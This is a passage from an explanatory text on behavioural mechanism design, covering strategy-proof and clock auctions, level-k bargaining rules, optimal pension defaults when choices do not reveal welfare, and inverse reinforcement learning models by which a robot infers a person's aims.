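Rules that make the best strategy obvious can also reduce the need for trust. In 2017, the American communications regulator paid television stations to give up their broadcasting rights. It made each station a series of falling offers, and the station could quit at any point and stay on the air. Few stations could have checked the complicated software that decided which stations could share channels, but they didn't need to check it to see that they should quit when the offer fell below what their rights were worth to them.

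### Why the clock helps

Later experiments cast doubt on Li's explanation, though not on the clock's advantage. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, discusses an experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch in which people submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock run through the prices. They could not act while it ran, so honest bidding was no more obvious in Li's sense than in an ordinary sealed-bid auction. But the display removed about half of the difference in errors between the sealed-bid and clock auctions. Letting people bid live, which makes honesty obviously best, removed another 12 percent of the difference, but this effect was not statistically significant. Seeing rivals drop out accounted for nearly 40 percent, although it should not matter to bidders who know their own values.

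Zhang suggests that the clock leads people to compare neighbouring bids. For someone with a value of 40, a bid of 43 gives a different result from 42 only if the highest rival bid is between them, and winning would then cost more than 40. So 42 is better than 43, and the same argument shows that 41 is better than 42 and 40 is better than 41. Each step requires considering only one case. Zhang concedes that subjects may instead have learned from watching what happened to their bids.

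Obviousness seems to matter more when people share out objects. Bó and Hakimov tested a procedure in which people pick one object at a time but may lose it and have to pick again, so honesty is not obviously best. By Zhang's account, play was honest 75 percent of the time under this procedure, compared with 72 percent when people submitted a list and 98 percent in an obviously strategy-proof version. Yet people received no better objects in the obviously strategy-proof version, despite the extra honesty.

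Breaking a decision into small steps can also create more chances to go wrong. In *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) had pairs of people divide 20 units of a good, such as hours of tutoring, when each had a preferred amount. When both were asked to report their preferred amounts, they reached the intended division about half of the time. An obviously strategy-proof version moved the division one unit at a time and let either person stop it. People chose correctly more often at each step, but the final divisions were no better. Someone with a 95 percent chance of choosing correctly at each of ten steps has only about a 60 percent chance of getting all ten right. Pairs did best when they could see each other's tentative reports, and the divisions that would result, before the reports became final.

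### When no obvious rule is available

Many useful rules have no obviously strategy-proof version. Li's survey cites a proof that, for some school priorities, deferred acceptance has none. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025) cites a similar result for auctions of several objects. Even if each bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of the values of the objects in it, no obviously strategy-proof auction always gives the objects to those who value them most. But if the objects are substitutes and bidders' values are independent, there is always an obviously strategy-proof rule that achieves at least half of the highest possible expected value.

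Li's definition also classes some very hard problems as simple. If White can force a win from a chess position, the winning strategy is obviously dominant because its worst result is a win, but real players often miss it. Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan therefore proposed stricter definitions that limit how far ahead people must plan. The clock auction meets one of these definitions, because a bidder who only ever considers whether to stay in for one more dollar will still quit at the right price.

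A designer may be able to keep the rule and explain it better. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) proposes telling each participant that other people's reports determine a menu of options, and that she will receive the option on it that she ranked highest. Since she can't change the menu, she has no reason to lie. In a second-price auction, a bidder would be told that her rivals' bids set a price and her own bid decides only whether she buys at that price. Such explanations don't always make people more honest. When researchers tried this one with groups of five bidders, it didn't change how they bid, although a similar description did increase honesty in a voting procedure.

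### Designing for people who think one or two steps ahead

The opposite approach is to model how people reason, then choose the best rule for people who reason that way. In *level-k* models, people at level 0 act without strategy, for example by choosing at random. People at level 1 choose what is best against level 0, people at level 2 choose what is best against level 1, and so on. Economists use these models mainly for unfamiliar situations, where people have had no chance to learn what others do.

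Erika's and Peter's values for the piano are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If level-0 people name any price in that range at random, then under the midpoint rule Peter at level 1 bids two thirds of his value, and Erika at level 1 asks for a third plus two thirds of hers. They trade only if his value exceeds hers by at least a half, so they achieve only half of the possible gains. At level 2, each expects the other to bargain hard and so concedes more, and they achieve about 92 percent of the possible gains.

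A designer who suspects that people are at level 1 could use a different rule. Erika and Peter each state a value, and they trade if his is higher than hers by at least a quarter. The price is a third of the sum of the two stated values, plus a sixth. Under this rule, someone who thinks the other's number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 does best by stating their true value. People at level 1 think this, so they are honest. People at level 2 expect honesty, which gives them the same odds, so they are honest too, as is everyone at higher levels.

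| How both people reason | Gains under the midpoint rule | Gains under the adjusted rule | Gains if Erika makes one final offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 50% | 84% | 75% |
| Level 2 | 92% | 84% | 75% |
| Equilibrium | 84% | 84% | 75% |

The adjusted rule gains a great deal if people are at level 1 and loses a little if they are at level 2. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if both people take part willingly and nobody subsidises the trade, no rule can achieve more than this 84 percent in equilibrium. The midpoint rule exceeds this limit at level 2 only because Erika and Peter are both wrong about each other. Vincent Crawford (2021) reworked the 1983 analysis for level-k traders and showed that a designer can exploit such predictable errors. To do so, the designer needs to know how many steps people think ahead.

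Geoffroy de Clippel, Rene Saran and Roberto Serrano (2019) asked what a designer can achieve without knowing people's levels. Suppose a rule produces the intended result at every level from 1 up. A level-2 participant thinks that everyone else is at level 1. If she acted like a level-1 person with different preferences, she would get the result intended for that person. If she preferred that result to her own, she would imitate that person and the rule would fail. The rule must therefore satisfy almost the same condition as in equilibrium, that nobody gains by imitating someone with different preferences. So a rule that works at every level can't beat 84 percent for Erika and Peter either.

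Even the adjusted rule depends on what people imagine a level-0 person would do. If Peter values the piano at 0.7 and expects Erika to state some value between 0.5 and 1, his best reply is to claim about 0.87. A designer would need evidence about these expectations, which may differ between a piano sale and a wage negotiation.

Level-k models also miss some of the mistakes that matter most. In a second-price auction, an honest bid is best whatever a bidder expects others to do, so the models predict that everyone from level 1 up will bid honestly. A designer who relied on them would see no reason to replace sealed bids with a clock auction.

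The last column of the table comes from a much simpler rule, in which Erika names a price and Peter accepts or refuses. He only has to compare the price with his own value. She needs an idea of what buyers like him will pay, but not of what he believes about her. In *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (2018), Tilman Börgers and Jiangtao Li study rules that require no more reasoning than this. They prove that, for a sale between two people, every such rule has one side propose a price and the other accept or refuse it. Erika and Peter lose 9 percent of the possible gains compared with the adjusted rule, but the result is the same at every level in the table.

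### Tolerating mistakes

In 2009 the economist Daniel McFadden proposed that economists also judge mechanisms by how well they tolerate people's errors. People may make as many mistakes under a tolerant rule as under any other, but those mistakes do less harm. He also suggested building experiments into contracts and correcting people's responses statistically afterwards.

In the experiment with parents, the effect of misreporting depended heavily on the rule. Freer and colleagues also tested a rule that places students as high on their lists as possible, on average, but is not strategy-proof. About three quarters of parents misreported under either rule, so comparing honesty alone would have shown almost no difference. But under deferred acceptance, only 13 percent of parents changed their own assignment by misreporting, always for the worse, compared with 47 percent under the other rule.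 Although misreporting mattered less under deferred acceptance, parents got schools about half a place lower on their true lists.

To judge in advance how well a rule will tolerate mistakes, a designer needs some idea of the mistakes people will make. *Behavioral Mechanism Design as a Benchmark for Experimental Studies* (Levine, 2025) offers a simple model as a starting point. It assumes that a third of people are selfish, a third act at random, and a third are ethical, meaning they will give up something, within limits, to raise everyone's welfare. Levine set the model's other values using data on attitudes to risk and on how much people give away when they decide alone. He found that the model did well at predicting the results of fifteen experiments on coordination, bargaining and shared projects, with some exceptions.

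Random players were essential to this success. In one coordination game, more than 27 percent of people still did not choose the most common action after nine rounds, although models without random players predict that everyone will choose the same one. If a third of people choose at random between a right and a wrong option, and everyone else chooses correctly, a rule that needs all four members of a group to be right will work only 48 percent of the time.

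Levine admits that none of his stark assumptions is likely to be true. He intended the model as a benchmark for experiments with experienced students and ordinary stakes, so a designer can use it to look for fragile rules but shouldn't expect it to predict how parents will choose schools. Random choice also describes some common mistakes poorly. Parents who move popular schools down their lists all make the same kind of error, so their mistakes don't cancel out as random ones might.

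The approaches therefore differ in what a designer has to assume.

| Approach | Assumption about people | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy-proof rule | They see that honesty is best | Many misreport, and the harm depends on the rule |
| Obviously strategy-proof rule | They can compare best and worst results and carry out a plan | Mistakes build up over many steps |
| Rule built for level-k reasoning | They start from the expected level-0 behaviour and, for some rules, think a known number of steps ahead | The rule does worse than a simpler one |
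| Tolerant rule | Their mistakes are of the kinds the designer tested | Some other mistake does serious harm |

How much reasoning a designer can safely assume depends on who takes part. Li points out that the users of these mechanisms range from schoolchildren and fishermen to telecommunications companies advised by game theorists. A company with that advice can probably manage a sealed-bid auction. A parent who chooses a school only once can't learn from a mistake. The designer then has more reason to give up some efficiency for a rule that is easy to follow or does little harm when misunderstood.

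## Set policy when choices do not show what people value

Parents who are confused about a school-choice procedure can submit the same lists as parents who dread disappointment, so the school authority can't use past lists to tell them apart. But it should steer the confused parents towards an honest list and leave the others alone.

People's choices can fail to show what they value even when those choices are perfectly consistent. The economist Douglas Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, describes someone who can split a prize with a partner or keep it all. He always splits it because he would feel guilty keeping it, but he might be happier if somebody else gave him the whole prize. A planner can't find out by offering to let somebody else decide, because accepting that offer would also make the person feel guilty. The same difficulty arises with machines that learn people's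 aims from their behaviour.

### Why people stay with a default

Much of the research on this problem concerns default options. When an employer enrols new staff in a pension at a set contribution rate, many keep that rate, whatever it is. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, describe this behaviour with two numbers. People choose as if leaving the default cost them an amount *g*, but only a share *p* of that amount is a real loss. A person therefore leaves only if

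value of her best option − value of the default > g

but if she does leave, her welfare is

value of her best option − p · g

Several explanations of her behaviour fit this description, and each implies a different *p*.

| Why she stays | Real share p |
|---|---|
| Leaving takes effort that she would really mind | 1 |
| She gives future benefits only 70 percent of the weight they deserve | 0.7 |
| She expects the paperwork to take four hours, but it takes one | 0.25 |
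| She clings to whatever she has, for no good reason | 0 |

An employer can estimate *g* by observing how unattractive a default has to be before people leave it. But *p* has no effect on what anyone chooses, so the employer can't estimate *p* from these choices.

Suppose that an employee's best option is worth 300 more to her than the default, and that *g* is 1,000, so she stays with the default. If the employer removes the default and makes her choose, her welfare changes by 300 − 1,000*p*, which is zero when *p* is 0.3. She gains 300 if the cost is entirely imaginary (*p* = 0) and loses 700 if it is entirely real (*p* = 1).

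Making everyone choose has no effect on people who would have left the default anyway. The others would have stayed because a better option would gain them less than *g*. If *p* is 1, forcing them to choose therefore makes them all worse off and is the employer's worst policy. If *p* is 0, it is the best policy, because they all get what they want and lose nothing by choosing. Goldin and Reck prove that this holds for any set of options, unless everybody wants the same one, in which case the employer can make it the default.

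When *p* is high, a good rule of thumb is to set the default that the fewest people leave, as Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2003. Few people then have the trouble of leaving, and those who stay usually get something close to what they want. Goldin and Reck prove that this is the best policy if *p* is high enough and three conditions hold. The trouble of leaving must be unrelated to what people want, their ideal rates must cluster symmetrically around a single peak, and they must mind a rate that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. Without these conditions the rule can fail, because it is based only on how many people leave and not on how much the others dislike the default.

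### When an employer should make people choose

Goldin and Reck applied the model to an American firm that adds 50 cents to every dollar an employee contributes, up to 6 percent of salary. They estimate that 60 percent of employees act as if leaving the default were costly. *g* averages about 5 percent of salary across all employees, or $2,028 for someone on the median salary of $40,000.

The best policy changes when *p* is about 8 percent, where the real cost of choosing is about $160 for the median employee. The firm should make everyone choose if the real cost is lower than that, and set the default at 6 percent, the rate that the fewest people opt out of, if it is higher.

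Goldin and Reck suspect that the cost is below $160. The median employee earns about $19 an hour, so choosing a rate would have to take more than eight hours to cost that much. Filling in the form usually takes less than an hour, though comparing the options takes longer. If choosing took two hours in total, she would have to value her time at about $80 an hour for the cost to reach $160. This is reasonable evidence about the time involved, but some people may dislike thinking about pensions so much that their wage greatly understates the cost.

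An error in the estimate of *p* would also matter much more under one policy than under the other. The table shows how much worse off the median employee would be than if she got her ideal rate without effort.

| Policy | Loss if p is 0 | Loss if p is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Default of 6 percent | about $160 | about $200 |
| Everyone must choose | $0 | about $1,760 |

With the default, only employees who opt out bear a real cost, and they tend to have a small *g*. If everyone must choose, the cost also falls on the tenth of employees whose *g* is above 15 percent of salary. An employer who thought every value of *p* equally likely would expect compulsory choice to cost employees 2.3 percent of salary, against 0.4 percent for the default. An employer who wanted to minimise the largest regret would also favour the default, because its largest regret is about $160, against $1,560 for compulsory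 choice. The employer therefore needs to be fairly sure that *p* is low before making people choose.

The calculation so far assumes that people save the right amount when they choose for themselves. But they may save too little, for example because retirement seems far away. In Goldin and Reck's estimates, if employees who choose for themselves save about 7 percent less than they should, compulsory choice is no longer the best policy even when *p* is 0. With a larger shortfall, the best default rises, eventually to the plan's maximum of 15 percent. Researchers disagree about how common such shortfalls are. Their estimates of the share of Americans who save the right amount for retirement range from less than half to more than 80 percent.

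### Why an earlier study found a stable answer

In 2015, by contrast, Bernheim, Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov had found that their estimate of the best pension default hardly varied across several models of why people stay with the default. Their data included the same firm.

The two studies disagree mainly because they considered different designs. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov looked for the best default among contribution rates that the law allowed. Goldin and Reck confirm that among rates from 0 to 15 percent, 6 percent is best whatever the value of *p*, because the employer's contribution makes that rate attractive to so many people. The value of *p* matters only when the firm can also make people choose. A default of 90 percent of salary, for example, would do that, but Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov excluded such rates because they exceed legal limits. Goldin and Reck reply that a firm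 can make choosing a rate a condition of employment.

The earlier result is therefore correct for the designs it covers, but it doesn't show that an employer can ignore *p*. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov treated only about 1 percent of *g* as real in some of their calculations. At that value, Goldin and Reck's estimates imply that compulsory choice does better than the 6 percent default.

An employer can make people choose by removing the default or by charging those who stay with it. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov warned that a charge could do great harm if some people never respond. An employee who doesn't open her post, for example, would pay it every month. Removing the default avoids this harm, provided that somebody makes sure she answers.

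### How much people must exaggerate the cost

*Optimal Default Options* (Bernheim and Mueller Gastell, 2020) derives a more general threshold for cases where *g* is small. If people's ideal rates are spread smoothly, the employer should want few people to leave the default when *p* is above one third, and many to leave it when *p* is below.

Suppose that *g* is 1,000 for everyone, and that the loss from staying at the default grows with the square of the distance between the default and a person's ideal rate. People stay as long as this loss is below 1,000. If ideal rates are spread evenly over the range in which people stay, the average loss of those who stay is a third of the maximum, or about 333. Staying saves each of them a real cost of 1,000*p*, so as a group they are better off staying if *p* is more than one third.

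When people differ, the employer should weight each person who stays by

g · (p − 1/3)

and choose the default with the highest total. People with a high *p* count in favour of a default they accept, and people with a *p* below one third count against it. If ideal rates are unrelated to *g* and *p*, the employer can ignore the weights and just count how many people leave. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell need neither the symmetry nor the single peak that Goldin and Reck assumed, but their result is exact only in the limit as *g* shrinks to zero. They used simulations to check that it is a decent guide for larger costs.

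The pension threshold of 8 percent is much lower than one third because the pension data don't fit these assumptions. Many employees want exactly 6 percent, where the employer's contribution stops growing, and they lose nothing by staying there. If half of those who stay want exactly the default, the average loss among everyone who stays falls to a sixth of *g*, and the threshold falls to one sixth. The estimated costs are also so large that many people would stay at almost any rate on offer, including people whose possible gain is only a small part of *g*.

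Bernheim and Mueller Gastell show that when some people want exactly the same option and *g* is small enough, the employer should minimise the number who leave the default, no matter how much people exaggerate the cost. This is because almost everyone who stays would have picked that option anyway. An employer can get some idea of whether this applies by counting how many people pick 6 percent when the default is something else.

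A fine for staying could correct the exaggeration directly. Suppose the real effort of leaving is worth 200, but the employee gives future benefits only a fifth of their proper weight, so she acts as if leaving cost 1,000. If staying carries an immediate fine of 160, leaving costs her only 40 more than staying. She then leaves if a fifth of the benefit exceeds 40, which is exactly when the benefit exceeds the real effort of 200. The employer can return the revenue to all staff as an equal bonus. But the right fine depends on *p*, and would be zero if the whole cost of 1,000 were real. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell add that an employee might escape the fine by changing her rate slightly without thinking about it.

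### Ranking options only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule that doesn't require the designer to know *p*. It compares a person's choices across *frames*, which are features of how a choice is presented, such as the order of names on a ballot, that change what people choose but not what is good for them. One option counts as better than another only if the person never, in any frame, chooses the second when the first is available. Bernheim and Rangel show that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling a person's choices.

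In a 2016 article, Bernheim describes someone who will accept between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on how the choice is framed. The rule implies that owning the object is worth between $3 and $5 to her. A programme that provides the object makes her better off if it costs her $2 and worse off if it costs her $6. If it costs her $4, the rule can't determine whether she is better or worse off.

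It often doesn't help choose a default either. Suppose that the employee acts as if leaving cost 1,000 when she has to fill in the form today, but only 100 when she commits herself a month ahead. In both cases, she would leave for a gain above 1,000 and stay for a gain below 100. Her actual gain is 300, so she would stay in the first case and leave in the second, and the rule doesn't rank the two options. A designer most needs guidance when frames lead to different choices, but the rule gives none in those cases.

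Bernheim and Mueller Gastell work out when an employer can still select a default for a whole workforce. In their model, one frame treats the full cost *g* as real and the other only the share *p* of it. If *p* is above one third, both frames favour the default that the fewest people leave, so the employer doesn't need to choose between the frames. In the example, *p* would be 100/1,000, or 0.1, which is below one third, so the two frames could favour opposite policies.

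The designer can narrow the gap by disregarding choices that people make because they misunderstand their options. Bernheim describes American visitors to London who look left and step in front of a bus coming from the right, which nobody thinks shows what they want. He counts a choice as a mistake if the person misunderstood her options, the information available to her could have corrected the misunderstanding, and she would choose differently without it.

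He and two colleagues used this idea to study financial education. One asset in their example is $10 invested at 6 percent a day, compounded for 15 days. Another simply pays $24 after 15 days, which is the same amount. Suppose a man would pay $15 for the first and $20 for the second. If he also fails a test on compound interest, there is good reason to disregard the $15 and conclude that both assets are worth $20 to him.

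In other cases it is harder to show that people have made a mistake. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers buy less when displayed prices include tax than when shops add it at the till. They assumed that the choices with tax included showed what shoppers wanted. Bernheim objects that most shoppers knew about the tax when asked, so they may not have misunderstood anything. The displayed tax may have made them think about giving money to the government, which they dislike. A designer who disregards the choices made under either display, without evidence of a misunderstanding, is only assuming that those choices were mistaken.

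Agreement between frames doesn't guarantee the right answer either. Yusufcan Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that a person may always choose one product over another because she never notices the second, which she would prefer. The rule would then rank the two products in the wrong order.

### Giving weight to each frame

In *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Naik and Reck (2024) look for a rule that always gives an answer. They assume that one frame shows a person's true preferences but that the planner doesn't know which. The planner therefore has to weigh a person's welfare in one frame against her welfare in another, much as a government weighs one citizen's gains against another's losses.

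The simplest method is to give each frame a weight and maximise the weighted average of welfare. For the employee with a gain of 300 and a *g* of 1,000, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the whole cost is real and an 80 percent chance that none of it is. Making her choose then raises her expected welfare by 0.8 × 300 − 0.2 × 700 = 100. The planner would get the same result by setting *p* to 0.2, so under this rule only the average value of *p* matters.

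A planner may also dislike policies that look good in one frame and terrible in another. Naik and Reck represent this by subtracting a penalty based on the variance of welfare across frames. If the employee stays, her welfare doesn't change in either frame, so the variance is zero. If she has to choose, the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1,000², or 160,000.

Finally, the planner may not trust any single set of weights and may judge each policy by how well it does under the least favourable weights that seem plausible. This applies maximin to the weights.

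| Rule | Score for making her choose | Score for letting her stay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, 20 percent chance that the cost is real | 100 | 0 | make her choose |
| Weighted average minus a thousandth of the variance | −60 | 0 | let her stay |
| Worst case, with the chance anywhere from 10 to 40 percent | −100 | 0 | let her stay |

A planner who knew what everyone in a workforce wanted could make that each person's default, which would be best under any weights. Naik and Reck study a planner who knows only how ideal rates are distributed. In their example, the planner should force people to choose only if that is best under every plausible weight. With Goldin and Reck's threshold of 8 percent, an employer sure that *p* is between 1 and 7 percent would make people choose, while one who thought *p* might be 15 percent would set the default at 6 percent.

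### Reference points and taxes

People often judge an outcome by comparing it with a reference point, and they mind falling short of it more than they enjoy exceeding it. Suppose a woman would retire at 66 if she ignored the official retirement age. If the government sets that age at 68, she may work longer than she would otherwise like, or retire at 66 and feel that she has lost something. The government may not know whether to treat this feeling as real harm or as a mistake, but 66 is the better official age either way, because she then retires when she wants to and feels no loss.

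An extreme reference point might also work if her feeling of loss is a mistake. If the official age were 90, another year of work would barely reduce her sense of loss, so she would probably ignore the official age and retire at about 66. But if the feeling is a real harm, this policy is among the worst available. Aversion to disagreement and concern for the worst case are both reasons to avoid it. Naik and Reck acknowledge that they probably give the planner more power to set reference points than is realistic, since the official retirement age, for example, also affects pensions and public finances.

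When a planner is unsure whether people's choices are mistakes, the best tax can be a compromise. Lottery players behave as if the jackpot were more likely than it is, which may be a mistake or may reflect the pleasure of dreaming about it. Suppose this adds $1 to what players will pay for a ticket. If the extra dollar is certainly a mistake, the best tax is $1 a ticket, with the revenue returned to the public, but if it reflects real enjoyment, there should be no tax. A planner who thinks there is a 60 percent chance of a mistake and maximises expected welfare should set the tax at 60 cents.

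If the planner considers any chance from 40 to 80 percent plausible, the worst case for someone who buys tickets is an 80 percent chance that the extra value is imaginary, so the cautious tax is 80 cents. Aversion to disagreement is also a reason for a higher tax, because the two views differ more about people's welfare when people buy more tickets.

With an unpleasant activity, caution has the opposite effect. Suppose each gym visit seems $1 more unpleasant beforehand than it may really be. Using the same probabilities, the weighted average supports a subsidy of 60 cents a visit. In the worst case, the extra unpleasantness is probably real, so the cautious subsidy is only 40 cents.

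These calculations require the planner to compare levels of welfare between frames. The lottery example assumes that someone who buys no tickets has the same welfare under both views. If that were true instead of someone who buys ten, the worst case for someone who buys five would be that the pleasure is real, and the cautious tax would be 40 cents. People would make the same choices in each frame under either assumption. Zero tickets seems the more natural starting point, as does staying put in the default example, but Naik and Reck admit that they haven't solved this problem.

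### Whether true preferences exist

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that much of this research rests on a false picture of the mind. In that picture, each of us has an inner rational person with consistent preferences, and psychological errors distort that person's choices. They see no good psychological reason to believe in this inner person. Suppose a diner takes cake when cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is. He may know exactly how both taste and how they affect his health, and still want whichever is in front of him more. In that case, correcting his errors wouldn't reveal which he truly prefers.

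Bernheim largely agrees. He writes that he may be troubled by a financial setback, pleased by a good wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, without any overall sense of how well he is doing. He weighs these things only when he has to choose or answer a question, and the weights may depend on the circumstances. On this view, true preferences are "fictions". He concludes that economists should respect the choices people make with a correct understanding, and accept that some policies cannot be ranked. He thinks that when the Bernheim–Rangel rule gives no ranking, this can accurately describe the person.

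Naik and Reck reply that it is hard to say what makes a feature of a choice a mere frame without some idea of true preferences. They also allow that nobody may ever be able to find out which frame is the true one. The planner can then treat the weights as moral judgements about how much each view of a person's welfare should count. This answers part of the objection, but while measuring how long pension forms take should help to settle *p* if it is a fact, two well-informed planners can disagree about it indefinitely if it is partly a moral judgement.

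A planner can sometimes set policy without deciding whether impatience is a mistake. Economists often model impatience by assuming that people give extra weight to whatever happens now. Bernheim counts six interpretations of one such model, each with different implications for policy. In some, a single person makes a mistake or resists temptation, and in others, several selves with different aims follow one another. Naik and Reck show that planners who disagree about the interpretation can still agree on a policy. Suppose a life has three days, and on each day a person gives that day twice the weight of each of the others. If the planner counts the person's views on all three days equally, each day gets a total weight of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The planner therefore treats the days equally, as a perfectly patient person would.

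But this works only if people are equally impatient throughout their lives. If the person were patient on the third day, the totals would be 4, 4 and 3, and the planner would have to decide whether the early days deserved the extra weight. The calculation also gives people preferences about past days, which Naik and Reck find philosophically confusing.

Sugden prefers to judge policies by the opportunities they give people. This avoids the need to find true preferences, but it gives the employer little help. An employee's opportunities are almost the same whether the firm sets a default of 6 percent or makes her choose, because she can have any contribution rate she likes either way.

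### Who sets the weights

A planner might estimate the weights from the choices of people who seem free of the suspected error. In a study of taxes on sugary drinks, Hunt Allcott, Benjamin Lockwood and Dmitry Taubinsky looked at people who knew a lot about nutrition and reported no problems of self-control. They estimated the mistake by comparing how much these people drink with how much otherwise similar people drink. But people may learn about nutrition because they already care more about their health, in which case part of the difference reflects their tastes.

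Asking people how they feel has problems too. Bernheim points out that happiness surveys have no fixed scale. If people use the middle of the scale for their usual state, average answers will stay the same even if everyone's life improves. Brain scans are also ambiguous, because greater activity in one region when a reward is immediate could reflect bias, temptation or an ordinary preference.

Researchers can also ask people to choose between policies, for example by asking how much they would pay to receive or avoid a nudge. This gives people a say, but they may make the same mistake about the nudge as they make about the original choice. Another method is to infer a government's assumptions from its existing policy. A government that forces people to choose presumably thinks that *p* is low, but it may be wrong.

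All of these methods need some judgement that data can't test. Economists who study income tax face a similar problem, because the best tax depends on how much more an extra dollar matters to a poor person than to a rich one. They usually leave that judgement to others and calculate the best tax for each answer. Goldin and Reck's threshold similarly lets people who disagree about *p* see whether their disagreement affects the policy.

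The person who sets the weights may also have an interest in the result. A firm that matches contributions pays more when its staff save more, so it has a reason to favour a low default. It could defend a low default by claiming that employees who stay at that rate prefer it. Publishing the value of *p* behind the decision would let employees challenge it.

### Whether caution favours the status quo

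In the default example, caution tends to keep people at the default. Both frames agree about the welfare of someone who stays, so the planner risks a bad result only when people leave. But caution doesn't always favour the existing policy. A firm with a default of zero would still have to change it to 6 percent, and the cautious lottery tax is higher than the ordinary one. These rules favour policies under which the different views of welfare agree, whether or not those policies are already in place.

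In practice, the Bernheim–Rangel rule is more likely to preserve existing policy. When it gives no answer, officials will probably keep the current policy, although the rule doesn't support that any more than the alternative.

Minimising the largest regret avoids some of this bias, because it also counts the gains a planner misses by leaving people alone. Suppose *g* is 1,000 and *p* could be anything from 0 to 1. If an employee would gain 300 from a better option, the largest regret is 700 from making her choose and 300 from letting her stay, so the planner should let her stay. If she would gain 600, the largest regret is 400 from making her choose and 600 from letting her stay, so the planner should make her choose. A planner who looked only at the worst case would let her stay both times.

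## Infer people's aims from what they do

A household robot has to serve one person in thousands of small matters, and nobody can write down in advance everything she wants. Designers therefore often have the machine infer her aims from her behaviour, which researchers call *inverse reinforcement learning*. The machine works out a reward, which is a score for each outcome, from what she does, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it is given the reward and looks for behaviour that earns a high total.

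How much a mistake in the inferred reward matters depends on how the reward is used. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a machine that only has to copy an expert can work well with the wrong reward, as long as the copy is good. The reward does need to be right if the machine has to act for someone in situations she never faced.

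### From actions to aims

The designer first needs a model of how likely each action is under each possible aim. Bayes' rule then reverses it:

P(aim | action) ∝ P(action | aim) · P(aim)

where P(aim) is the prior probability of that aim. The standard model makes better actions exponentially more likely:

P(action | aim) = exp(β · value of the action) / Σ exp(β · value of each available action)

Here β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks what is best for her. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action. Researchers call this model Boltzmann rationality or noisy rationality. It has the same form as the multinomial logit that Alibaba used to choose product displays.

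Suppose a robot fetches lunch for Maya. She either prefers soup by 1 unit or prefers salad by 2, and the robot starts by treating the two as equally likely. If β is 1, she would choose soup 73 percent of the time if she prefers soup and 12 percent of the time if she prefers salad. After she chooses soup once, the probability that she prefers it rises to 86 percent, and after she chooses it again, to 97 percent. If β were 0.1, the first choice would raise the probability only to 54 percent. How strongly her choice counts as evidence therefore depends on how careful the designer assumes she is.

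### Similar options and repeated mistakes

The exponential rule predicts poorly when some options are nearly identical, because it treats each one as separate. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, showed people a map with two equally short routes around an obstacle, and 47.5 percent chose the one on the left. Other participants saw the same map with two more routes on the right, similar to the one already there. The exponential rule predicts that the left route's share will fall to 23 percent, because it now competes with three others, but 41 percent chose it. A rule that counts the three similar routes as roughly one option predicts 47.5 percent, which was statistically compatible with the result. If someone went left, a robot that relied on the exponential rule would overestimate how much they liked that side.

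The rule also assumes that mistakes are random and cancel out over time, but many don't. Suppose that a visit to the gym is worth 1 to Maya, but beforehand each visit seems 2 units worse than it is. With a β of 1, she goes on 27 percent of days, or about three days in ten. The robot considers two possibilities, that a visit is worth 1 or −1 to her. After ten days with three visits, the exponential rule gives odds of 55 to 1 that a visit is worth −1. After twenty days with six visits, the odds are about 3,000 to 1, and the robot might cancel her membership. After the first ten days, a model that included her reluctance would give odds of 29 to 1 that a visit is worth 1 to her.

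### People who act and people who teach

A person who knows that a machine is learning from her may behave differently. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two kinds of people. *Literal* people do what is best for them, perhaps with some noise, while *pedagogic* people choose actions that will show the robot what they want. A literal robot interprets everyone as literal, and a pedagogic robot interprets everyone as pedagogic. A designer who isn't sure which kind of person the robot will meet needs to know which assumption is safer.

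Their example is a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. Its owner demonstrates a walk, and she finds the grass and the pavement equally convenient. If the grass is off limits, she takes the pavement. If it is allowed, a literal owner takes each route half of the time, but a pedagogic owner always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot starts with equal probabilities for the two rules and then sees her take the pavement, its conclusion depends on which kind of owner it assumes. A literal robot, which assumes a literal owner, gives a probability of two thirds to the grass being off limits. A pedagogic robot, which assumes a pedagogic owner, gives a probability of one, because such an owner would have walked on the grass if it were allowed.

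Suppose the payoff for crossing the grass later is 6 if it is allowed and −12 if it isn't, and the payoff for keeping to the pavement is 0. The robot can also ask first, which lowers the payoff by 1. After seeing its owner on the pavement, the literal robot asks, while the pedagogic robot keeps to the pavement without asking.

| Average payoff | Pedagogic owner | Literal owner |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 3 | 1.5 |
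| Literal robot | 2.5 | 2.25 |

Both mismatched pairs involve a wrong model, but the pedagogic robot with a literal owner does much worse than the literal robot with a pedagogic owner. Milli and Dragan prove that the first pair can never do better than the second in any task where the person and the robot share a payoff, written U(person, robot). The proof has three steps.

1. The pedagogic robot makes the best possible response to a pedagogic person, so U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal).
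2. A pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does, because helping that robot is the point of teaching. So U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal).
3. The literal robot makes the best possible response to a literal person, so U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic).

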